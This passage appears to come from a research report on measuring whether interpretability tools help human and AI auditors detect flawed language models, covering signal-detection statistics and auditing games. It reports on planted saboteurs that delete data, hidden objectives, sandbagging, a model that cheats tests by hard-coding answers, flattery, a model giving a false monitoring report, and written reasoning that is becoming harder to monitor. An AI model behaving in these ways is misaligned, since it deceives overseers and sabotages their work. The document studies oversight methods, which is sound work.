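Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of flawed and sound models, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. Our overseer without a tool flagged 60% of 20 flawed models and 20% of 20 sound ones. The two terms are 0.080 and 0.102, so the standard error is √0.182, or about 0.43. Her d′ of 1.09 therefore has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 1.9, or from slightly better than guessing to very good.

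With tool B, her d′ was 1.68 with a standard error of 0.45. The improvement is 0.59, and its standard error is √(0.43² + 0.45²), or about 0.62. The interval for the improvement runs from −0.6 to 1.8, so one person's results can't show that the tool helped. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement this large, she would have to judge about 175 models of each kind with the tool and as many without it. That is 700 models in total, which would take about 117 hours at ten minutes each.

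The approximation is unreliable in small tests. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, calculated the exact values and found that the usual confidence interval is accurate only with at least 50 to 100 trials of each kind. With 16 of each and a true d′ of 1.5, the real standard error is 0.54, while the formula gives 0.49. Small tests also bias d′, and the size of the bias depends on the number of trials. Miller simulated experiments in which everyone had the same ability but some people had 20 trials of each kind and others had 80. The group with fewer trials appeared significantly better in 8.8% of the experiments, instead of the expected 2.5%. Researchers should therefore give people the same number of models with and without the output.

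The precision of d′ also depends on how readily someone flags models. *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance* (Schwarz, 2021) gives the example of an observer who judges 14 signals and 14 non-signals. With 10 hits and 4 false alarms, d′ is 1.13 and its standard error is 0.50, so the observer is significantly better than chance. If the observer answers "yes" more freely and makes 13 hits and 9 false alarms, d′ is nearly the same (1.10), but the standard error rises to 0.61 and the result is no longer significant. An interpretability output that makes people more suspicious can therefore make their ability to detect flaws harder to measure.

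### When there are no false alarms

An overseer who raises no false alarms may still have a false-alarm rate well above zero. If her true rate is F, the chance that she passes n sound models in a row is (1 − F)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an overseer wrongly flags none of the sound models she examines, the 95% upper confidence limit on her false-alarm rate is 14% for 20 models and 78% for two. To show that the rate is below 5%, she would have to examine 59 sound models without flagging any. With more than 30 models, 3/n is a close enough approximation of the limit, where n is the number of models. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

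Adding participants doesn't make up for testing only a few models. If 200 participants all pass the same two sound models, they give 400 correct verdicts, which puts the 95% upper limit on the false alarm rate at about 3/400, or less than 1%. But that limit applies only to those two models. At the same confidence level, up to 78% of other sound models could still be of a kind that sets off false alarms.

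### Rotating models through the conditions

To learn about both people and models, researchers need many of each. Every participant should judge many models, but never the same one twice. Judd and colleagues describe a counterbalanced design that meets both requirements. Researchers split the models into two sets, each with flawed and sound models, and split the participants into two groups.

| | First set of models | Second set of models |
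|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | With the output | Without the output |
| **Group 2** | Without the output | With the output |

Every participant works both with and without the interpretability output, and every model appears in both conditions. An unusually difficult model or a careless participant therefore lowers performance equally in both.

In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022), 75 crowd workers rated 15 question-answering models. That is a respectable number of models, but each worker rated only one, so each model had only five raters. Higher ratings for one model could therefore mean that it was better or that its raters were more generous.

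Even with rotation, more people can't fully make up for too few models. An output may help a lot with one flaw and not at all with another. Adapted to a change in d′, Judd and colleagues' reasoning gives roughly:

SE² ≈ 2ω²/M + (τ² + V)/N

Here M is the number of flawed models, with an equal number of sound ones, and N is the number of people. ω is how much the output's effect on the evidence varies between models, τ is how much the improvement in d′ varies between people, and V is the chance variation in one person's verdicts. As N grows, the second term approaches zero while the first stays the same.

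The table is based on the overseer's hit and false-alarm rates with no tool and with tool B, and on a guess that ω and τ are both 0.5.

| People | Models in the test | Total verdicts | Standard error of the change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **200** | 1 flawed, 1 sound | 400 | 0.76 |
| **10** | 20 flawed, 20 sound | 400 | 0.36 |
| **40** | 20 flawed, 20 sound | 1,600 | 0.22 |
| **200** | 20 flawed, 20 sound | 8,000 | 0.17 |
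| **40** | 100 flawed, 100 sound (each person judges 20 of each) | 1,600 | 0.17 |

Having 10 people judge 40 models gives a far better estimate than having 200 people judge two, for the same number of verdicts. The last two rows of the table are equally precise, although one needs five times as many verdicts. A study with about 50 people and 20 models of each kind would usually detect an improvement of 0.59. But if the true improvement were half as large, the chance of detecting it with that many models would stay below 50% however many people took part. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* describes the same limit for psychology experiments.

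Researchers often overlook the number of models when they plan a study. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), an experiment on how people interpret AI explanations, used a method that counts only people to calculate that it needed 318 participants. Its analysis did allow for differences between test questions.

Models count as separate evidence for a claim only if they differ in ways relevant to that claim. Five bone-age models that rely on the same hospital tag and differ only in their random starting points provide five training runs but only one flaw. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, so for a claim about hidden behaviours in general, the sample size is closer to 14. The problem is worst in small audit trials, where a few teams may spend days on a single model.

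### The probit model

Researchers can analyse all the verdicts together with a mixed-effects probit model, a form of regression that estimates d′ and c while allowing for differences between people and between models. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) explains how to set one up. With an interpretability output added, it looks like this:

P(person i flags model j) = Φ(b₀ + b₁S + b₂T + b₃ST + person terms + model terms)

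Φ reverses z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a probability. S is +½ for a flawed model and −½ for a sound one. T is 1 if the person has the output and 0 if not.

If we ignore the person and model terms and set T to 0, then z(H) = b₀ + b₁/2 for flawed models and z(F) = b₀ − b₁/2 for sound models. The difference between them is b₁, so b₁ is d′ without the output. Their average is b₀, so b₀ is −c. Setting T to 1 adds b₂ to b₀ and b₃ to b₁, so b₃ is the change in sensitivity and b₂ is the change in threshold with its sign reversed. A positive b₂ therefore means that people flag more readily.

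| | b₂ (readiness to flag) | b₃ (sensitivity) |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool A** | +0.59 | 0 |
| **Tool B** | +0.29 | +0.59 |

Tool B caused no extra false alarms, but its b₂ is positive because the midpoint from which c is measured moved when the curves moved apart. The main question in a test of flaw detection is whether b₃ is above zero. An analysis that reports only whether people with the output flagged more models estimates b₂.

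The person terms allow participants to differ in their threshold, their ability and their response to the output. These differences can be large, as in the firearms study. The model terms allow some models to look more suspicious than others, and the output to help more with some models than with others.

Results look more certain than they are when the analysis leaves out differences in how people respond. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested whether written explanations made people feel that they understood AI visualizations better. In the main analysis, the researchers assumed that the explanations affected everyone equally. When they let the effect vary between people, its standard deviation was 0.49, larger than the average effect of about 0.35. If the effects are normally distributed, the explanations lowered about a quarter of the participants' ratings of their own understanding.

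*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes close to the recommended design. Its 693 participants judged whether a person or an AI had written each text, with the help of explanations from several methods. They gave 7,455 verdicts on 678 texts, or about 11 per person. The analysis allowed for differences between people and between texts, and included a term like b₃ because, in a pilot, some explanations had seemed to nudge people towards answering "human" regardless of who wrote the text. The researchers used a logistic curve instead of Φ, which usually makes little difference.

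For graded ratings, an ordinal version of the model estimates several thresholds at once. *Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia* used it to check whether students with and without dyslexia differed in how well they could tell their spelling mistakes from their correct spellings, or only in how readily they expressed doubt.

Assuming that the two bell curves have equal widths can inflate d′. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* examined 11 datasets from visual detection tasks. The ordinary d′ averaged 1.85, while a measure that used confidence ratings to allow for unequal widths averaged 1.43. The overestimate was larger for people with stricter thresholds.

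### The multi-reader multi-case method

Radiologists have the same problem when they test whether a new kind of scan helps doctors. They call the doctors readers and the patients' images cases, and a multi-reader multi-case analysis allows for chance differences in both. One version works as follows:

1. Researchers calculate the area under the ROC curve for each reader, with and without the new scan, and average the difference over readers.
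2. They draw a new set of readers at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and a new set of cases in the same way, then recalculate the average difference.
3. They repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how much the answer depends on which readers and cases happened to be in the study.

Medical studies have often made the opposite of the mistake Clark found. According to *Docs are ROCs* (2020), when researchers combine readers' hit rates and false-alarm rates separately, they almost always base the confidence intervals on the number of cases and ignore the number of readers. Most such studies have fewer than ten readers, so differences between readers add a lot of uncertainty.

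The area under the curve doesn't show whether the output changed people's thresholds, so researchers would have to report c separately.

*Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a study in which clinical readers worked with or without an AI system. An online platform assigned each reader nine fixed pairs of task and condition. It hid the correct answers, other readers' answers, and any answers to the same case from the other condition. A test of interpretability outputs could use a similar arrangement.

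### Experts and crowd workers

The participants should resemble the people who will use the output. Crowd workers are much easier to recruit than machine learning engineers. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) tested explanations of text classifiers on 173 crowd workers for about $4,000. But crowd workers may lack the knowledge that makes an output useful. In *Explanation Navigator*, 71% of participants reported less than moderate familiarity with AI.

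Experts are scarce, and the table of standard errors shows that a study with ten of them can't reliably detect an improvement of 0.59. One compromise is to use crowd workers to choose between versions of an output, then test the best version on as many experts as possible. If a study includes both groups, researchers can use the probit model to estimate b₃ for each. To conclude that experts benefit more, they have to test the difference between the two values of b₃ directly. A significant result for experts and a nonsignificant one for crowd workers isn't enough evidence.

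### Attention checks, exclusions and practice

Some online participants click through without looking, which hides real differences, so researchers usually screen them out. Screening before the main study keeps the explanations from affecting who takes part. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* did this by giving people two examples without explanations and rejecting anyone who answered within five seconds, too fast to have read the text.

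Screening participants on performance is riskier. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) analysed only participants who had passed practice questions, which reduced groups of 100 to between 73 and 88, and acknowledges that this may have raised the accuracy rates. If the practice includes the interpretability output, such a rule could remove the people whom the output confuses, as Sixt and colleagues' exclusions may have done. It is safer to set attention checks in advance, use the same checks in every condition, and publish results both for all participants and for those who passed.

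People also improve as they go. If everyone judges 20 models without the output and then 20 with it, practice alone could raise d′ in the second half. Half of the participants should therefore start with the output. Even then, those who start with it may learn what to look for and keep that advantage when they no longer have the output, which would make the output seem less useful. Researchers can check for this by comparing the two groups on the first half alone. They can also add each model's place in the order to the probit regression to see whether the output's benefit grows or fades over a session.

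### Registering the analysis and reporting a null result

With so many choices to make, researchers could try several analyses and publish the most favourable one. Preregistration prevents this by having them publish their plan before they collect data. For a test of flaw detection, the plan should include the numbers of people and models, the exclusion rules, the scoring of "unsure" answers, the full probit model, and the smallest improvement in d′ worth having. The exclusion rules should cover models as well as people, because dropping one model whose flaw nobody caught can change a result as much as dropping several participants.

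Researchers can still run other analyses if they label them as unplanned. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* does this, for example, with a check added after three of the seven explanation texts were found to contain hints about performance. Its main analysis had 128 participants but only seven texts, so the results generalize better to other people than to other explanations.

A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that the interpretability output doesn't help or that the study was too small to detect a benefit. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* reports that none of its explanations helped people predict the classifiers' answers, but most of its groups had only 25 people. A confidence interval shows which sizes of improvement the data rule out.

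Suppose two teams each estimate that an output raised d′ by 0.10, and both had registered 0.40 as the smallest improvement worth having. In the first study, the standard error is 0.22 and the interval runs from −0.33 to 0.53, so a worthwhile improvement is still possible. In the second, the standard error is 0.10 and the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.30, so the researchers can say that the output doesn't help enough. They can also explain that, for an overseer who catches 60% of flawed models and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones, an increase of 0.30, the upper limit, would mean catching 71% of flawed models without flagging more sound ones. Both teams also need an interval for the change in c.

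## Auditing language models with interpretability tools

An auditing game tests overseers under conditions close to those of a real audit. One team plants a behaviour in a language model, and a second team investigates the model without knowing what the behaviour is, then reports what it finds. The auditors choose their own questions and follow up anything odd, so they have to search for evidence as well as judge it. If some of the models have no planted behaviour and the auditors don't know which, the game can measure false alarms as well as correct detections.

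### Human auditors

Anthropic audits each new Claude model before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe a game they ran there to test whether the audit would catch a model that sabotaged the company's own work. They trained three saboteurs, which would, for example, delete data or give unhelpful answers, mainly when the task concerned Anthropic. The saboteurs were "overt" because they hadn't been trained to hide this behaviour. Two closely related models that weren't saboteurs served as the comparison.

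An automated auditing agent called Petri tested the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He judged all five models correctly, putting the probability above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for both sound models.

Someone guessing at random would classify all five models correctly once in 32 attempts, or once in ten if they knew that exactly three were saboteurs. The result is therefore probably not luck, but five models are too few to estimate error rates precisely. At 95% confidence, catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a true hit rate as low as 37%, and clearing both sound models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

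The audit needed the human researcher because the agent's own report and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had scored most of the incriminating transcripts correctly, but it then averaged those scores with all the others, which hid the evidence. If ten transcripts out of 2,000 scored 10 for sabotage and the rest scored 2, the average would be 2.04. The researcher instead read the highest-scoring transcripts, where the sabotage was plain.

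The averages were not enough because the sound models had faults of their own and behaved worse than the Claude models that the public uses. One gave a false report when its task was to monitor another system. These faults made the test harder and more informative, for the same reason that decoys do.

The auditor that Treutlein and colleagues describe relied on what the models did and wrote, including their scratchpad notes, and used no evidence from interpretability. Because the auditor's score was perfect, an interpretability tool couldn't have improved it. Testing such a tool would require models whose sabotage a person sometimes misses. The researchers suggest training models to conceal their behaviour or to sabotage in ways that look like honest mistakes.

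Human auditors had mixed results in two earlier auditing games. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams found a hidden objective in a 2025 game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the UK AI Security Institute's game, in which the auditors at first classified only one of five models correctly and flagged all three benign ones.

### AI agents with 12 different tools

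Most recent comparisons of auditing tools use AI agents in place of human auditors. AuditBench, which has 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, uses Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor. The agent can always chat with the model, and in most conditions it has one extra tool. An audit succeeds if any of the agent's ten guesses about the hidden behaviour is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model in each of 13 conditions, for a total of 11,648 audits.

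The best tools were black-box tools, which use only a model's input and output text. One has the model continue the opening of an ordinary text, outside the chat format. Another supplies the first words of the model's answer, and a third has the model write the user's next message.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Audits with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 35.5% |
| **One of the three black-box tools, with the agent writing the prompts** | 34.5% to 35.0% |
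| **Text continuation, with a helper model writing the prompts** | 58.0% |
| **User messages, with a helper model** | 53.2% |
| **First words of the answer, with a helper model** | 51.6% |
| **Transcripts from Petri** | 30.9% |
| **Steering the model's activations towards honesty** | 22.3% |

The same three techniques didn't help the agent when it had to write its own prompts, but helped it a great deal when another model wrote a varied batch for it. Anyone who tested them only with the agent's own prompts would have concluded that the techniques don't work.

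The 58.0% success rate also depends on how the models were trained. Half of them had learned their behaviour from documents, and a tool that has a model continue a document suits them unusually well. The tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups of document-trained models, which implies an average of about 31% on the models trained with conversations.

The agent also tried tools that read or change a model's internal activity. For the sparse autoencoder, the researchers ran each model on 50 general questions, collected the labels of the most active features at each position in the text, and had a language model discard positions where the labels had no common theme. The filtered labels still helped little on any of the four groups of models. Activation oracles helped more and outperformed chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

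These tools' performance depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The researchers used a weaker and a stronger form of training to stop models from admitting the behaviour. On document-trained models with the weaker form, the five tools that use internal activity averaged 46.9%, versus 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger form, the five tools did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points for document-trained models and 3.8 for the others.

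### One case where feature labels helped

One hidden behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation, which appeared only when a conversation turned to specific laws. On one model with this behaviour, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's feature labels included AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the model revealed its scepticism.

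An overseer might hope to use feature labels this way, as hints about where to look that can then be checked with ordinary questions. But the example is favourable, because it was chosen from 56 models and is one of the 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools. In a single comparison, a difference this large would arise by chance at most about one time in 100. Activation oracles raised the success rate on the same model to 14 of 16, and two of the black-box tools raised it to 15 of 16.

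None of the tools that use the model's internal activity helped the agent find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. The agent usually found it when a tool had the model write user messages, because many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic.

### Why useful evidence didn't help the agent

While building the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether the outputs contained information about the hidden behaviour. Some tools passed this check but didn't improve the audits. The researchers looked through the transcripts and found three problems.

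The agent often left a tool unused. In two thirds of the audits where it could prompt a model to continue a text, it never did. When it could choose the first words of an answer, it often picked words the model would probably have written anyway.

Some tools also made the agent less likely to use good strategies. When it had summaries of Petri's transcripts, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of these audits it used its questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. It found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 audits with Petri's transcripts and in 60 of 64 without them. Steering towards honesty was worse, because the steered models often produced false confessions.

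Finally, the agent sometimes failed to interpret good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder's output included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is closely related to the flaw, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for cheating. Similarly, Petri's summaries correctly described another model as growing increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent reported flattery.

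It would be useful to record how participants use an interpretability output, such as a heatmap, as well as their verdicts, because the remedy depends on why the output didn't help. If most participants never open it, they need a better interface or more training, but if it gives them false leads, the method needs to be more accurate.

AuditBench measures only the hit rate, because every model in it has a flaw and it doesn't penalize wrong guesses. The confessions from honesty steering lowered the score because they wasted the agent's time. In a company that also audited models without flaws, they would have led to false accusations as well. A tool that scores 58.0% might produce more false accusations than chat alone, or fewer, and AuditBench wouldn't measure the difference.

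### Written readouts in audits

Anthropic tested natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into prose, in an auditing game with a single target. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. The auditor, again an AI agent, won if it identified the motivation.

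In earlier versions of this game, interpretability tools helped auditors by leading them to the training data that caused the problem. This time the auditor had no access to that data, and the researchers hadn't trained the autoencoder on it either. The auditor won 12% to 15% of the time with the readouts and less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

Greater suspicion can't easily explain this gain, because the auditor had to name a specific motivation, not just report that something was wrong. But the auditor still failed in at least 85% of its attempts, and the game included only one flawed model and no sound ones.

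The readouts have also helped with a flaw that nobody planted. During training, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the readouts repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, well before the model wrote any Russian. This led them to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. In this case, the researchers could check the explanation against the training data.

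Interpretability readouts often can't be scored for accuracy because there is no independent record of what the model concluded. In one safety test of whether a model would take destructive actions while writing code, the readouts described the situation as a test 16% of the time, although the model never wrote this itself. The figure was 26% for a standard set of programming problems and under 1% for ordinary conversations with users. The low figure for ordinary conversations shows that the readouts don't mention tests everywhere. But tests differ from ordinary conversations in many ways, and a method that reacted to one of those differences, rather than to the model recognizing a test, could produce the same pattern. Rewriting the tests to be more realistic made such readouts less common, which partly addresses this concern.

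### True and false claims about natural behaviour

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues published another test of the same kinds of tool, and this one counts false alarms. It uses the claims from CHIVE, each stating that a particular edit to a prompt would substantially change how often a model behaves in some way. For Gemma-3-27B, 682 claims were true and 612 were false.

Another language model, the predictor, read the original conversation and the claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could use an interpretability tool up to five times. For example, it could ask an activation oracle a question about a passage, or request readouts or feature labels for up to 32 positions in the text. The table gives the area under the ROC curve.

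| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. To find a setting that worked, the researchers varied the number of tool calls and the number of positions per call, and left another model running overnight to improve the instructions. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the predictor, no setting changed the area by more than about 0.01.

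The tools did change individual answers. With readouts, Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. If we count "this edit matters" as a flag, accuracy on true claims is the hit rate, and the false-alarm rate fell from 26% to 19%. The readouts made the predictor more reluctant to say that an edit mattered (c rose from 0.02 to 0.27) but no better at telling which edits did (d′ was 1.26 without them and 1.21 with them). An evaluation that used only false claims would have shown an improvement of seven points.

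Two examples show how the gains and losses cancelled out. In the first, Gemma wrongly explained a fragment of machine-generated code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The predictor initially attributed the error to the surrounding code, but revised its answer after seeing the readouts, which repeated the phrase about optimisation at every position and never referred to the surrounding code. The revision was correct, because Gemma gave the same wrong explanation when shown the fragment alone. In the second, Gemma filled in the name of a streaming channel that the user never mentioned. The readouts referred to famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that the name came from a celebrity. In fact, Gemma had copied a default value from elsewhere in the prompt, which the predictor had rated slightly more likely than not before it saw the readouts.

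### Why the two kinds of test disagree

Karvonen and colleagues think the main reason is that planted behaviours look out of place inside a model, while natural ones usually come from something ordinary in the prompt. A readout that repeats a phrase from the prompt adds nothing to what the auditor can already read. The auditor needs to know whether the phrase caused the behaviour, but the cause was explicit in the readouts for only 3 of 479 true claims.

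Weaker hints were common but not very useful. A language model that wasn't told which claims were true found a supporting hint in the readouts for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Judging claims only by whether they had a hint would give a d′ of about 0.45, and most of that information was already in the conversation.

AuditBench gives this explanation some support. Its tools for reading internal activity helped mainly on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against admitting their flaws. Narrow training on documents is known to leave readable traces. The tools didn't help on the models that were harder to audit in other ways.

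The tasks also differ. Auditing games involve coming up with an idea about what is wrong, whereas CHIVE involves judging whether a given claim is right. A tool might be good for suggesting ideas and poor for checking them. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the readouts are much use even for suggesting ideas, at least when explaining a behaviour that somebody has already noticed. They took four cases in which the readouts had suggested a cause, including the answers in Russian, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for five possible causes. In every combination of case and model, the cause suggested by the readouts was among the first three suggestions at least 60% of the time.

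The challenge is fair, but it rests on only four cases, and people who already know a cause may describe the behaviour in a way that hints at it. An investigator with three plausible guesses still has to decide which to pursue first. Somebody also has to notice the behaviour before anyone can describe it, which is the hard part of searching for an unknown flaw.

The studies also differ in how much the auditor could do without the tool. Auditors using chat and other tools almost never found the hidden motivation in Claude Haiku 3.5, so there was a lot of room for improvement. The CHIVE predictors already did well from the conversation alone, and nobody knows how much better they could have done, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment. The studies also used different target models and autoencoders.

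An experiment could separate some of these explanations by varying both the task and the origin of the behaviour. Auditors would judge true and false claims about planted and natural behaviours, and search for the causes of both kinds, with and without the same tool. If the tool helped with planted behaviours in both tasks and with natural ones in neither, the difference would probably be due to how the behaviours arose.

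### Whether agents can stand in for people

There are strong practical reasons to test with agents. Even at one hour per audit, AuditBench's 11,648 audits would take one person nearly six years of full-time work. Agents can also start each run with no memory of the last, which makes it possible to compare many tools on the same models. This is hard to do with people, because someone who has learned a model's secret can't audit it again. Anthropic's audits already use an agent with these tools, so for that purpose a test with agents directly measures whether the tools help their actual user.

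But an agent's results may not carry over to people. In the sabotage trial, a person used the agent's transcripts to find two saboteurs that its report had missed. A programmer who saw a feature label about competitive programming formats might well have thought of cheating on tests, so a tool that fails with an agent could still work for an expert. The reverse is also possible, since an agent can read thousands of readouts without getting tired or skipping the dull ones.

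One agent's results don't even reliably predict another's. The readouts barely changed the scores of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but lowered Gemini's from 0.793 to 0.654. The AI overseers in Chen and colleagues' restaurant study also reacted very differently to longer accounts. In this respect, a study with one agent is like a study with one participant, even if the researchers run it many times.

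Checking an agent by its agreement with human experts also has problems. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent repeat six published analyses of circuits, groups of components that together carry out a task inside a language model. The agent designed experiments to find out what each component did, and it did fairly well when a second language model compared its descriptions with the published ones.

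The score turned out to be hard to interpret. The agent's underlying model seemed to have memorised at least one of the published analyses, and it could guess others from superficial clues. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments of its own scored about as well. Some of the published descriptions were also doubtful. The experts had described one component as attending to the previous word, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts, that word received the most attention only 42% of the time.

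An agent that has memorised the planted behaviours is no longer blind to them, and this problem will probably get worse. The 14 AuditBench behaviours are public, so a future agent may learn the list in training and guess from it without examining the target model. Researchers who use agents will need to keep some planted behaviours secret and replace them regularly.

Researchers could reasonably use agents to find out which models are too easy or too hard to audit, and which versions of a tool are worth testing with people. Before relying on agents for more than this, they could give the same few dozen models to both agents and people and check whether a tool moves d′ (sensitivity) and c (response bias) in the same direction for both. If a tool makes agents less likely to report a flaw but people more likely to, the agents' results don't predict how people will use it.

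### Feature labels in tests with people

User studies of feature labels have mostly measured whether people find the tools pleasant and easy to use. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for exploring the features of a small language model. The user types a concept, and the system suggests which layers to search and maps the features, placing related ones close together. The user can then enter text to see whether a feature activates, or strengthen the feature to see how the model's writing changes.

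Twelve people with some knowledge of sparse autoencoders tried the system. After 20 minutes of training, they spent 20 minutes finding the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a subject of their choice. They then rated the system on ten statements, such as "It is easy to use the system". The average ratings ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5.

These ratings are encouraging for the design, but they don't show whether the labels help anyone find a flaw. The study had no flawed model and no comparison group using a simpler tool. People can also be satisfied with an explanation that doesn't improve their performance, as the chess-puzzle experiment with placebo explanations showed.

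In a demonstration from Li and colleagues, a user looking for features about superheroes found one that seemed relevant, then tested it on new text. It responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not to a traditional hero such as Hercules. An overseer who trusted her first impression would have been wrong about what the feature does. This suggests that a better detection study would include features with misleading labels. The study could measure how often those labels mislead people, and whether people who can test a label on their own text raise fewer false alarms than people who only read it.

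The study of a news-article classifier came closer to flaw detection because it asked people which features were associated with the classifier's mistakes. But participants asked that question already know the classifier makes mistakes. A full test would give people both flawed and sound language models, with feature labels for some and only the models' answers for the rest. The sabotage trial had a human auditor and sound models but no interpretability tool, and *ConceptViz* gave people a tool but no flaws to detect.

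### Reliability in everyday use

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Until recently, the team mainly aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them down into understandable parts. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic gave similar advice when it introduced the text readouts in May. Its researchers look for themes that recur across a readout rather than relying on single statements, and they try to confirm their findings by another method.

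Priorities have changed partly because reading what a model writes may become less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Much of the evidence in the sabotage trial came from transcripts and scratchpads, and the CHIVE predictors did well from conversations alone. If newer models' text is less informative, overseers without interpretability tools will do worse, and a tool that adds nothing today could become useful without being improved. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the comparison with each new generation of models.
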